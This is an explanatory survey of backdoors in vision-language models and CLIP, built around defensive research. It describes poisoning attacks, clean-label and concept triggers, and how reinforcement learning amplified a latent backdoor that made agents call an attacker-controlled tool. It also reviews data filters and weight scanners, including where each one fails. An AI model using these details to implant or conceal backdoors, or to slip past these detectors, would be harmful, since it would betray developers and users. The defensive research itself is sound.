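The benchmark also reports CIDEr, a captioning score that is a poor guide to whether a backdoor has harmed a model. CIDEr compares the phrases in a model's caption with those in captions people wrote for the same picture. COCO's human captions are typically one short sentence, so a model that writes an accurate paragraph can get a low score, and one that has learned to write short captions can get a higher score without understanding pictures any better. The researchers warn that such differences in format and style can change CIDEr substantially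 during fine-tuning.

### Whether a defence removes the backdoor

The 2025 version of *BackdoorVLM* offers little on defences, and lists detecting poisoned data and removing backdoors among the things it does not properly support. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a similarly named benchmark, covers both attacks and defences, but only for text-only language models.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) provides better evidence on VLMs. It compares defences against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter model. One defence, Fine-Pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may be using them, and then fine-tunes what remains. The table gives the attack success rates in captioning after Fine-Pruning. The first four attacks come from work on image classifiers,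 while TrojVLM and VLOOD target generative VLMs.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 after Fine-Pruning | Qwen3-VL after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.6% | 96.9% |
| Blended | 86.9% | 55.1% |
| WaNet | 52.3% | 1.2% |
| ISSBA | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| TrojVLM | 3.7% | 70.3% |
| VLOOD | 0.8% | 22.7% |

Fine-Pruning almost eliminated a BadNets backdoor on LLaVA-1.5 but left the attack working nearly every time on Qwen3-VL. Against WaNet, it worked better on Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. The paper reporting these results proposes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to get the best out of Fine-Pruning. Even so, with differences this large between two models, a user can't assume a defence will work on a third.

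### How far the laboratory results carry

Both models in *BackdoorVLM* are small by current standards. LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, remains common in this field partly because researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones, and *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes it as a standard choice for that reason. The text-only experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that size alone doesn't protect a model, but researchers can't infer the success rate for a VLM with hundreds of billions of parameters from a test on one with seven billion.

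The researchers also did the fine-tuning themselves, and their choice of method greatly affected the success rate. With the small patch at 5%, perceptual hijack on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 59.5% of the time when they adjusted all the weights of the connector and language model, and 93.6% of the time when they trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute. An attacker who only contributes to a dataset cannot choose the method and may not know which one the developer will use. An attacker who releases a finished model can try several methods and publish the version that works best. The highest figures in the benchmark are the relevant ones for that attacker, and an average over 12 methods understates the threat.

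*TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) reports success rates of 78% to 100% for backdoors implanted in VLMs without fine-tuning or any other training.

Artificial triggers such as patches and odd words are convenient for experiments because a program can add them to any input, but real attackers could choose something less conspicuous. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers* reports that ordinary visual concepts, both concrete and abstract, can activate a backdoor. *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that insert a promotional slogan whenever their answer concerns a chosen object, with nothing added to the user's picture or question. That attack worked on five models, with three objects and two slogans. The benchmark's figures for patches and overlays can't be used to predict how reliably such triggers work, or how often they activate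 a backdoor by accident.

The five target behaviours also do not cover every kind of attack. The *ReShift* attack, for example, redirects a VLM's written reasoning when the trigger is present while keeping that reasoning realistic. The benchmark would not measure this change because its criteria only check for particular words in the answer.

*BackdoorVLM* measures each backdoor soon after implanting it, whereas a commercial model may go through more training before release. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as it did in some of the text-model experiments, but it can also strengthen one. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of two language-model agents to teach them to call a tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, they called it at most 0.2% of the time. Zhang then trained the agents with reinforcement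 learning, which rewards a model for good results, using clean data and an unmodified reward. Because the attacker's tool could supply correct answers, calling it earned more reward, and the success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and between 13% and 30% on new test inputs.

Those experiments did not involve images, and the mechanism depends on a tool that helps the model earn reward, so the figures don't apply to a VLM that writes captions. They do show that a near-zero success rate after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a poisoned model is safe to train further. One of Zhang's two agents was Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model. *BackdoorVLM* tested no closed models, so its success rates don't estimate how vulnerable commercial VLMs are.

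## How can poisoned examples be found in training data?

The attack success rates in published tests apply when the poisoned examples stay in the training data. Nobody can realistically check millions of image-caption pairs by hand to find a few hundred poisoned ones, so researchers have looked for measurements that distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones. Most of this work is on models like CLIP, and much of it uses the Conceptual Captions dataset (CC3M).

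### Early defences

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the first defences for CLIP in *CleanCLIP*, which tries to repair a poisoned model without searching for the poisoned examples. They trained a model on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. During fine-tuning, the model continued CLIP's usual matching of pictures with captions, but also learned to give each picture a vector similar to that of an altered copy, and to do the same for captions. A backdoor links a visual trigger to certain words, so training each encoder on its own kind of input should weaken the link.

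Both parts were necessary. With the usual matching alone, a patch trigger still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The new training alone cut this to 0.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from about 19% to 13%. Combining the two cut the attack success rate to 10.5% and kept accuracy at about 18%. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 53% of the time.

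This repair doesn't require the original training data, so someone who has only the weights can try it. But it doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor or whether the repair worked.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an existing detector, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which flags the examples with the lowest training loss. It found about 65% of the pairs with a patch. In a clean-label attack, where the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention the target, it found three out of 1,500. The captions in this attack are all correct, so checking for mismatched captions can't detect the poisoned pairs.

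SafeCLIP, a method from 2024, builds detection into training. It trains the two encoders separately, then briefly together, and then divides the pairs into a safe group and a risky group that it handles more cautiously. Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested it on poisoned versions of CC3M in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). SafeCLIP eliminated a patch backdoor, but a backdoor triggered by a faint second picture still worked 53.6% of the time, and an attack on one particular picture always succeeded.

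### Looking for isolated examples

Huang and colleagues turned to outlier detection, a much older branch of data analysis that looks for points unlike their surroundings. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Use its encoders to turn the pictures and captions into vectors.
3. Compare each picture's vector with those of the pictures and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs.
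4. Score how isolated the picture is compared with its nearest neighbours.
5. Rank all the pictures by score, remove the highest-scoring pairs, and train a new model on the rest.

The first step deliberately lets the model learn any backdoor in the data, because a model that has learned a trigger gives all triggered pictures similar vectors, far from those of ordinary pictures. In the complete dataset, each poisoned picture therefore has other poisoned pictures nearby. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.2 poisoned ones on average, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours in the batch are usually clean and distant. The researchers used batches to save time, but batching also helps to distinguish poisoned pictures from clean ones.

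The simplest score is the distance from a picture to its k-th nearest neighbour, or k-dist. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. A harmless picture of an unusual subject can also have distant neighbours, however. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing a picture's k-dist with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

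Here q is the image being tested and NN<sub>k</sub>(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. Suppose k is 16, q is 0.9 from its 16th neighbour, and each of q's 16 neighbours is 0.3 from its own 16th neighbour. Every ratio in the sum is then 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so q scores 3. If the neighbours' own distances were also 0.9, q would score 1, because it would be no more isolated than its neighbours.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines SLOF by raising each ratio to a power. The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality around the neighbour, which measures how quickly the number of nearby points grows with distance. On a flat surface, a circle with three times the radius has nine times the area, so a threefold difference in distance means a ninefold difference in density. With an exponent of 2, the picture in the example would score 3² = 9. SLOF is the special case where every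 exponent is 1.

DAO has the better theoretical justification, but using it made little practical difference. The two scores were almost equally accurate with one image encoder. With the other, plain k-dist beat both on half of the attacks.

### What the detector caught and missed

The researchers tested ResNet-50, an older image encoder that combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, and ViT-B/16, a newer one that divides the picture into patches. The table shows SLOF's AUC, followed by the share of clean pairs a developer would lose by setting the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs.

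| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | Clean pairs lost, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs lost, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.86% | 96.42% | 0.25% | 22.91% |
| Clean-label patch | 97.10% | 71.48% | 11.23% | 79.08% |
| Faint second picture | 99.88% | 88.43% | 0.03% | 62.72% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.74% | 86.16% | 4.36% | 56.07% |
| One chosen picture, no trigger | 99.96% | 98.51% | 0.06% | 5.72% |

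With an AUC of 88% for the faint second picture, catching 95% of that poison would mean throwing away most of the clean data. The detector did worst on clean-label poisoning of ViT-B/16, partly because that backdoor worked on only 19% of triggered images, so the model had not learned much for the detector to pick up. A weak backdoor doesn't explain the result for the faint picture, which worked 95.8% of the time.

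A developer can avoid much of this weakness by using ResNet-50 to score the data, and then training any other encoder on what remains.

To test whether filtering stops an attack, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on the rest. The attack success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of the nine attacks. It was 9.6% for an attack that used a photo filter as the trigger and 15% for one that used three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point, but these models classified only about 17% of ImageNet correctly to begin with, so a stronger model could lose more accuracy.

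Removing 10% of the data discards many clean pairs. Many of CC3M's links had expired, so the researchers could download only 2.3 million pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of those would be poisoned, and the filter would discard roughly 1,000 pairs for each poisoned one. Removing 1% stopped the patch attack, and removing 5% stopped most of the others. Accuracy held up partly because CC3M contains a lot of junk. The highest-scoring pictures included placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

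Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL. Training the first model took around another 100 processor-hours, or about a day on the same four processors. At the same scoring speed, CLIP's 400 million pairs would take just under two days. Training twice, once to find the poisoned examples and once without them, would require more computation than the scoring, although the first model could be smaller.

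The method also depends on poison being rare. For the patch trigger, SLOF's AUC stayed above 99.8% at poisoning rates up to 5%, then dropped to 63% at 10%, because poisoned pictures had enough poisoned neighbours in each batch. Raising k from 16 to 256 raised the AUC to 99.99%. A developer doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance, but Huang and colleagues consider 5% of a web-scale dataset too expensive for an attacker to poison.

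### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and looked through the highest-scoring pictures. Besides the placeholders, they found similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset.

That is more than twice the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis used to backdoor a model trained on CC3M. The researchers suspected that models trained on this data had acquired a backdoor by accident, so they used trigger inversion to search for a small pattern that would make a model match any picture to the cake caption. The recovered pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images in their own CC3M model.

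They then repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model that anyone could download and build on. It was released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models like CLIP. The trigger they recovered worked on 98.92% of test images. The model had been trained on CC12M, a larger collection of captioned web pictures that presumably also contains the cake pictures.

This counts as a natural backdoor because the model learned a trigger and a target behaviour from the data without an attacker planting them. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that predicts a caption. One visual pattern appeared hundreds of times with the same words, so the model could match those pairs by responding to the pattern and ignoring everything else. CLIP is supposed to recognise a birthday cake, but a fragment of one should not override the rest of the picture. With the pattern added, a photograph of a dog matches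 the cake caption better than any description of a dog.

The captions of these 798 pairs are accurate, as in a clean-label attack, so a filter that only checks for mismatches between pictures and captions would be unlikely to flag them.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. Trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so the researchers ran a comparison on their own model, targeting a caption about a great white shark. Two searches produced patterns that worked on 45.37% and 13.09% of images, far below the cake pattern's 92.38%. However, the cake search started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark searches started from random values. Starting from a picture of a shark would have made the comparison fairer. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the 798 pairs and see whether the cake pattern still works.

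Huang and colleagues had the training data, so they could inspect the images and captions behind the pattern. A developer with the same access could delete those examples.

### Newer filters

Huang and colleagues' method produces a ranking, but the developer must decide how much to remove. CASCADE, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, is designed to limit one kind of mistake. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that judges a new item by where its score falls among the scores of a reference group.

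CASCADE works in two stages and uses pretrained encoders. In the first stage, part of an image-captioning model predicts a caption vector for each picture. CASCADE measures how well the picture matches this prediction and how well it matches the real caption. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the caption is wrong. The 100 image-caption pairs with the largest differences become the reference group of presumed poison, pairs with clearly small differences count as clean, and the rest go to the second stage.

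The second stage looks only at captions. Poisoned captions tend to resemble one another because they all name the same target. CASCADE therefore calculates how unlike the reference captions each undecided caption is, on average, and does the same for each reference caption against the other 99. It then computes a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of reference captions at least as dissimilar}}{1+\text{size of the reference group}}$$

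Suppose three of the 100 reference captions are at least as dissimilar as the caption being tested. Then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.05, CASCADE would accept the pair as clean, because few of the presumed poisoned captions are so unlike the others. If 60 were at least as dissimilar, p would be about 0.60 and CASCADE would remove the pair.

With that cut-off, a poisoned pair that reaches the second stage has at most a 5% chance of passing as clean. This guarantee assumes that the reference pairs and the poisoned pair under test are interchangeable draws from the same population. But CASCADE picks the most extreme mismatches for its reference group, and 2% to 8% of those were clean in the researchers' tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised. The guarantee also does not limit how many clean pairs the filter discards.

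In tests on CC3M with nine attacks, catching every poisoned pair also meant flagging an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs. The average AUC was 98.67%, and the lowest scores were 94.53% for a clean-label attack and 93.58% for BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger. Training on the filtered data reduced the average attack success rate from 80.37% without a defence to 0.12%. With the CleanCLIP defence, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time.

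These results don't establish the paper's claim that CASCADE is better than DAO, because the paper's figures for DAO contradict each other. For one attack, the paper reports that DAO catches all the poison while flagging 3.33% of clean pairs, but gives DAO's AUC as 84.5%. If DAO did flag so few clean pairs, every poisoned pair would score as more suspicious than at least 96.67% of the clean ones, so the AUC would have to be at least 96.67%. Several of the paper's figures for ABL and SafeCLIP are also identical to ones that Huang and colleagues published for catching 95% of the poison, although the paper presents them as figures for catching all of it.

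The two studies also tested very different amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues mainly used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and never went below 0.3%, while Huang and colleagues detected a patch attack at 0.01%. At that rate, ordinary mismatches such as CC3M's placeholders could fill more of CASCADE's reference group. CASCADE might still detect the poison, since its AUC stayed above 87% even when the researchers made 80% of the group clean, but the statistical guarantee would no longer hold.

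Neither method was designed for the question-and-answer data used to fine-tune generative VLMs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter tested on 19 attacks, nine of which target VLM fine-tuning. It assumes that an attacker can make each poisoned example look normal, but that the examples must still push the model toward the same behaviour. The filter looks for signs of this, such as an uncommon phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures, or examples whose pictures resemble one group of examples while their texts resemble another. It ranks the data in five ways, finds examples near the top of several rankings, and uses them to estimate how much data to remove.

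On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean data. It caught 99.2% of the examples in the attack by Zhong and colleagues, in which the picture contradicts the text. A simple filter based on picture-text similarity caught only 13.2% of them.

Removing most of the poison did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in one attack on CLIP, yet the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94%, because the remaining poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor. In a test of another attack, it missed all the poison at every poisoning rate tested below 5% and discarded 10% of the data. It also removed 5% to 20% of the examples in datasets that contained no poison, so a developer can't treat a removal as evidence of an attack.

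The same study casts doubt on how widely Huang and colleagues' detector works. The detector removed only 7.4% of the poison on average, and did no better than chance on a patch attack like the one it had detected almost perfectly in Huang and colleagues' own tests. However, Li and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and their patch test used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, compared with 2.3 million in the original test. A model trained on so few pairs may not learn vectors distinct enough for the detector to work. Until somebody tests both filters on the same large dataset, developers have no good basis for relying on either one alone.

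### Who can run these checks

All these filters need the training examples, which usually only the developer has. Customers of a closed model therefore can't use them, and neither can users of most open-weight models, including CLIP, which are released without their training data.

Outsiders may not be able to repeat the check exactly, even when the dataset is public. Huang and colleagues could not obtain about a million of CC3M's pairs, so they would have missed any poisoned pictures among them. An attacker who buys an expired domain could also serve a poisoned picture while the developer is downloading the dataset and a harmless one later. An outside inspector would then check different pictures from those the model was trained on, unless the developer had kept its own copy or published hashes.

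People who fine-tune a model, including customers of a closed model's fine-tuning service, can check the examples they add but not the data used to train the original model. To detect poisoning from that earlier data, users of an open-weight model have to look for traces of it in the weights.

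## Can scanning the weights show that a model has a backdoor?

Published scanners can find many of the backdoors they were designed for, but they also flag clean models, and no scan of the weights can prove that a backdoor is absent. Most scanners use the weights to run the model and calculate how small changes to the input would affect its output, rather than reading the weights directly. An inspector can then search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like, by looking for a small change that forces the model towards one output whatever the original input was. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

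Getting a clean image classifier to label every picture "dog" takes a large change to the pictures. If the classifier has a backdoor for "dog", adding the attacker's trigger is enough, and that trigger is usually small. An unusually small change that works on every picture is therefore a warning sign.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and have no language component. The test describes a possible trigger with a pattern and a mask. The pattern gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far that colour replaces the original:

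$$x'_{ij}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij}+m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Here x is the original picture, Δ the pattern, m the mask and x′ the altered picture. Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it completely. For each label t, the search adjusts the mask and pattern to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

The first part measures how far the model f is from giving the label t to the altered pictures. The second part penalizes large masks, where |m| is the sum of the mask's values. Without this penalty, the search could paste a picture of the target over everything. The researchers adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the trigger still worked on more than 99% of clean pictures.

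The search produces one mask for each label, and the test then checks whether any mask is much smaller than the rest:

$$\text{anomaly score}=\frac{|\text{mask size}-\text{median size}|}{1.4826\times\text{median deviation}}$$

The median deviation is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

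Suppose the typical mask in a traffic sign classifier has a size of 100 and the median deviation is 10. If the mask for "speed limit" has a size of 20, its score is 80 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, and the test flags it. A label with a mask of 75 scores about 1.7 and passes. A label with a mask of 180 also scores about 5.4, but the test does not flag it because only an unusually small mask suggests a shortcut.

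Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored classifiers and their clean originals. Every backdoored model had a label that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In two of the backdoored models, however, the test also flagged labels that the attacker had not targeted. There was one such label in a face recogniser with 2,622 labels, and there were 23 in another with 1,283. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall below the cut-off by chance, so a long list of labels makes false alarms more likely. (The clean version of that model had none, so the bell curve is only a rough guide.)

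The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they didn't always resemble the real ones. In one face recogniser, the recovered trigger was less than a tenth the size of the attacker's and was in a different part of the picture. An inspector can therefore find a backdoor without finding its exact trigger, but can't tell from how a recovered pattern looks whether anyone planted it.

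A search also can't find a trigger it can't represent. If it represents triggers as a mask and a fixed pattern, it can describe a sticker but not a slight warping of the whole picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, notes the same problem in models that locate objects in pictures, where trigger inversion misses the backdoor if it can't reproduce the precise form of the trigger.

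The test requires the weights and a set of correctly labelled pictures, and it relies on most labels having no backdoor. Checking all 1,283 labels of the face recogniser took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early.

### Image encoders

Neural Cleanse checks each of a model's labels, but an image encoder like CLIP's produces vectors instead. An inspector could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that, but the scan can miss the backdoor if the classifier's labels don't include the target, which the inspector may not know. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a score of 2.18 to a digit classifier built on the encoder, just enough to flag it. Classifiers for everyday objects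 and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49, too low to be flagged, because neither had the target among its labels.

Their own scanner, DECREE, works without labels. It relies on the fact that a backdoored encoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same vector. In one such encoder, random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, which rose to 0.99 when the researchers added the trigger. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask that makes unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder:

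$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;|m|\quad\text{such that}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>\beta$$

E is the encoder, N is the number of pictures in a batch, and β is the average similarity that the altered pictures must reach. DECREE flags the encoder if a very small mask is enough to reach β. DECREE gets only one mask per encoder, so it can't compare labels within one model as Neural Cleanse does, and it needs a cut-off that works across encoders.

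Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 image encoders, including versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and report consistently high accuracy. Accuracy counts missed backdoors and false alarms together, so it doesn't show on its own how often DECREE would flag a clean encoder. DECREE needs some clean pictures, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. It also assumes that the trigger is fixed and works on any picture.

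DECREE can't rule out a backdoor in the rest of a generative VLM, because a backdoor with a visual trigger can be in the language model alone, as in one of the *BackdoorVLM* tests.

### Triggers that need both an image and text

A search that changes only the picture can't find a trigger that needs both a patch and a specific word. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) searched for both parts together in visual question-answering models of an older design than today's generative VLMs. In these models, an object detector picks out 36 regions of the picture, and a second network combines them with the question to choose from a fixed list of answers.

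Searching for words is harder than searching for pixels because a program can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. TIJO starts with an arbitrary word and calculates how the model's error would change if the word's vector moved slightly in any direction. It then estimates from this which word in the vocabulary would reduce the error most, swaps that word in, and repeats.

For the image part, a patch in the picture has no effect if the object detector doesn't select the region containing it. TIJO therefore searches for a vector to add to the detector's description of all 36 regions, rather than for a patch. It runs this combined search for every possible answer and records the lowest error. A simple classifier, trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored, then determines whether that error is suspiciously low.

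On models whose backdoors needed both an image part and a text part, TIJO's AUC was 92%, while Neural Cleanse's was 50%, no better than guessing. TIJO's AUC fell to 67% when it searched for the image part alone and 46% when it searched for the text part alone. With the joint search, its AUC was higher for plain patches (97%) than for patches the attacker had optimised (86%).

Sur and colleagues report AUCs but no false alarm rate at a fixed cut-off. Some clean models also reached an error near zero, which the researchers attribute to natural backdoors. The recovered trigger's success rate was almost useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones, with an AUC of 53%, because the search could also find combinations that changed clean models' answers.

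TIJO also assumes that the object detector is clean and that the inspector has a collection of similar models, some with known backdoors. The study used a public set of more than 800 models. Nobody is likely to have such a collection for a newly released VLM.

### Faint triggers in prompt-tuned CLIP

Companies often adapt CLIP to their own categories by prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged. In one version, a small added network uses each picture's vector to adjust the text descriptions that CLIP compares with it. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays someone else to do the tuning and gets back a model with a backdoor in the small network. Both encoders are the originals, so scanning their weights would not reveal the backdoor.

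The trigger can be a faint change to the whole picture, which Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to finding. Its penalty on size favours large changes to a few pixels over tiny changes to all of them. CLIP-Inspector instead allows every pixel to change, but by no more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels. For each candidate label c, it searches for the change δ that maximises the average of

$$s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta)$$

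where s<sub>c</sub> is the similarity between the altered picture and label c, and the second term is the similarity to the strongest rival label. The scanner then measures how often the recovered change works on new pictures and how easily the search found it. It combines the two measures into a score for each label, and flags the model if any label is at least two standard deviations above the average.

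The test covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. CLIP-Inspector caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CLIP-Inspector's AUC was 97.3%, compared with 49.5% for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. The adapted version identified the correct target in only four of the 40 backdoored models and flagged 140 wrong labels.

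Jindal and colleagues gave the scanner a list of up to 50 candidate labels that always included the attacker's target. That is reasonable for a company that knows its own categories, but CLIP accepts any text as a label, so someone inspecting a general-purpose model wouldn't know which labels to try. All three of the scanner's mistakes were on datasets whose categories are hard to tell apart: aircraft models, textures and satellite images.

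The researchers also tried to defeat their scanner, CLIP-Inspector, by training a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger and not to close imitations. CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoor reliably, although the triggers it recovered were weaker. The training also reduced the success rate of the attacker's own trigger by 30% to 40%. The scanner needs about 1,000 unlabelled pictures and takes less than an hour on one A100 processor to check 50 labels.

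### Text triggers and natural backdoors

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scanner for CLIP's text encoder. The encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a vector for each. In a backdoored encoder, a text trigger dominates the sentence so strongly that all the token vectors become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8.

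Their scanner, AMDET, searches for something that has this effect. It avoids the problem of swapping whole words by inserting an invented vector near the start of the sentence, which need not correspond to any real word and can change gradually. The search has three aims:

- the vectors of all the tokens should become similar;
- the meaning of the sentence should move away from the original;
- the output should differ from that of a trusted version of the model that receives the same invented vector.

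AMDET needs about 4,000 ordinary sentences and a trusted version of the model to compare against, but not the training data, the trigger or the target. When the researchers removed the comparison, AMDET didn't catch any backdoored models. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned copy of CLIP can compare it with OpenAI's original, if they are willing to assume the original is clean. A newly trained model may have no trusted version to compare it with.

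Clean encoders can also have such a vector. The researchers found one in OpenAI's CLIP. When they added it to different descriptions and passed the results to an image generator, they got nearly the same picture each time. They consider this a natural backdoor. AMDET tries to rule out such cases by examining what happens close to the vector it finds.

AMDET moves the vector slightly in two directions and recalculates the search's error at each point on a grid. In a backdoored model, the error tends to rise smoothly on all sides, like a bowl, while in a clean model the surface is irregular. AMDET measures this with the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how a surface curves. Each point has two eigenvalues, and both are positive where the surface curves upwards in every direction. AMDET flags the model only if at least 80% of the eigenvalues across the grid are positive, or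 160 of 200 for a grid of 100 points.

An attacker trains the model to respond to the trigger, which should create a well-formed bowl, whereas a natural weakness arises by accident. This difference helps distinguish the two, but imperfectly. In tests on CLIP, raising the cut-off from 60% to 90% increased the share of flagged models that had backdoors from 63% to 78%, but reduced the share of backdoored models that AMDET caught from 100% to 90%.

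The main test used 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders of three types. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, given this equal split.

| Text encoder | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79% | 0% |

The false alarm rate for CLIP may be higher. In further CLIP tests with the same cut-offs, AMDET caught 97% of the backdoored models, but only about 76% of the models it flagged had backdoors. If those tests also used equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, AMDET wrongly flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

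The researchers made all the clean models by fine-tuning the three encoders on ordinary captions. The results therefore don't show how AMDET would treat a natural backdoor like the birthday cake in CC3M, which a model learned from hundreds of similar examples. Training on those examples strengthens an association much as training on poisoned ones does, so the surface around it might look just as smooth, and nobody can tell from the surface's shape whether the association was intended.

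### Models that write free text

None of the scanners described so far works on a current generative VLM as a whole. Trigger inversion needs a target output, and a model that writes free text has no list of possible outputs to try. The target behaviour could be a refusal, a slogan or one false detail in an otherwise correct description. An inspector can test for a few behaviours that seem likely, but would miss a backdoor with a different target.

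Text triggers are also hard to find because there are so many possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible triggers of one token and 125 trillion of three. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several search methods on text-only language models. Some older methods recovered a one-token trigger well, but only for some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate. They fell furthest behind the paper's own method on a three-token trigger.

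*EntropyScan* (2026) describes itself as the first method for deciding whether a large generative VLM has a backdoor. It looks for unusual patterns in how the model distributes its attention over the picture, and doesn't use trigger inversion.

### Using a recovered trigger for repair

A recovered trigger can help remove a backdoor even if it doesn't match the attacker's. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) developed *InverTune*, a three-stage repair for CLIP.

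1. Find the target. InverTune adds the same disruptive pattern to many pictures and checks which label becomes more common. In a model with a backdoor for "mushroom", that label's share of the answers rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise, for a type of mushroom called an agaric, was 2 points.
2. Recover a trigger. A search like that of Neural Cleanse looks for a mask and pattern that push pictures towards the target while changing their appearance and their vectors as little as possible.
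3. Retrain the neurons involved. InverTune compares the model's internal activity with and without the recovered trigger, and groups together the neurons that respond to it in similar ways. It then trains only the most affected ones to respond alike in both cases, while keeping the model's matching of ordinary pictures and text close to what it was.

The researchers tested InverTune against six attacks. BadCLIP was the hardest to remove. InverTune cut its success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. CleanCLIP, the earlier repair method that fine-tunes on clean data, left BadCLIP with a 75% success rate. When the researchers skipped InverTune's second stage and used the disruptive pattern from the first, BadCLIP still succeeded 54.33% of the time. This suggests that the recovered trigger captures something specific to the backdoor that a general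 disruptive pattern doesn't.

The loss in accuracy depended on the model. On a version of CLIP with a different image encoder, ViT-B/16, InverTune cut the attack's success rate from 99.90% to 0.09%, but accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

Jindal and colleagues also repaired their prompt-tuned models by training them to give the correct labels to pictures with the recovered trigger. This cut average attack success from 84% to 6% with no loss of accuracy, but it required labelled pictures, which detection did not.

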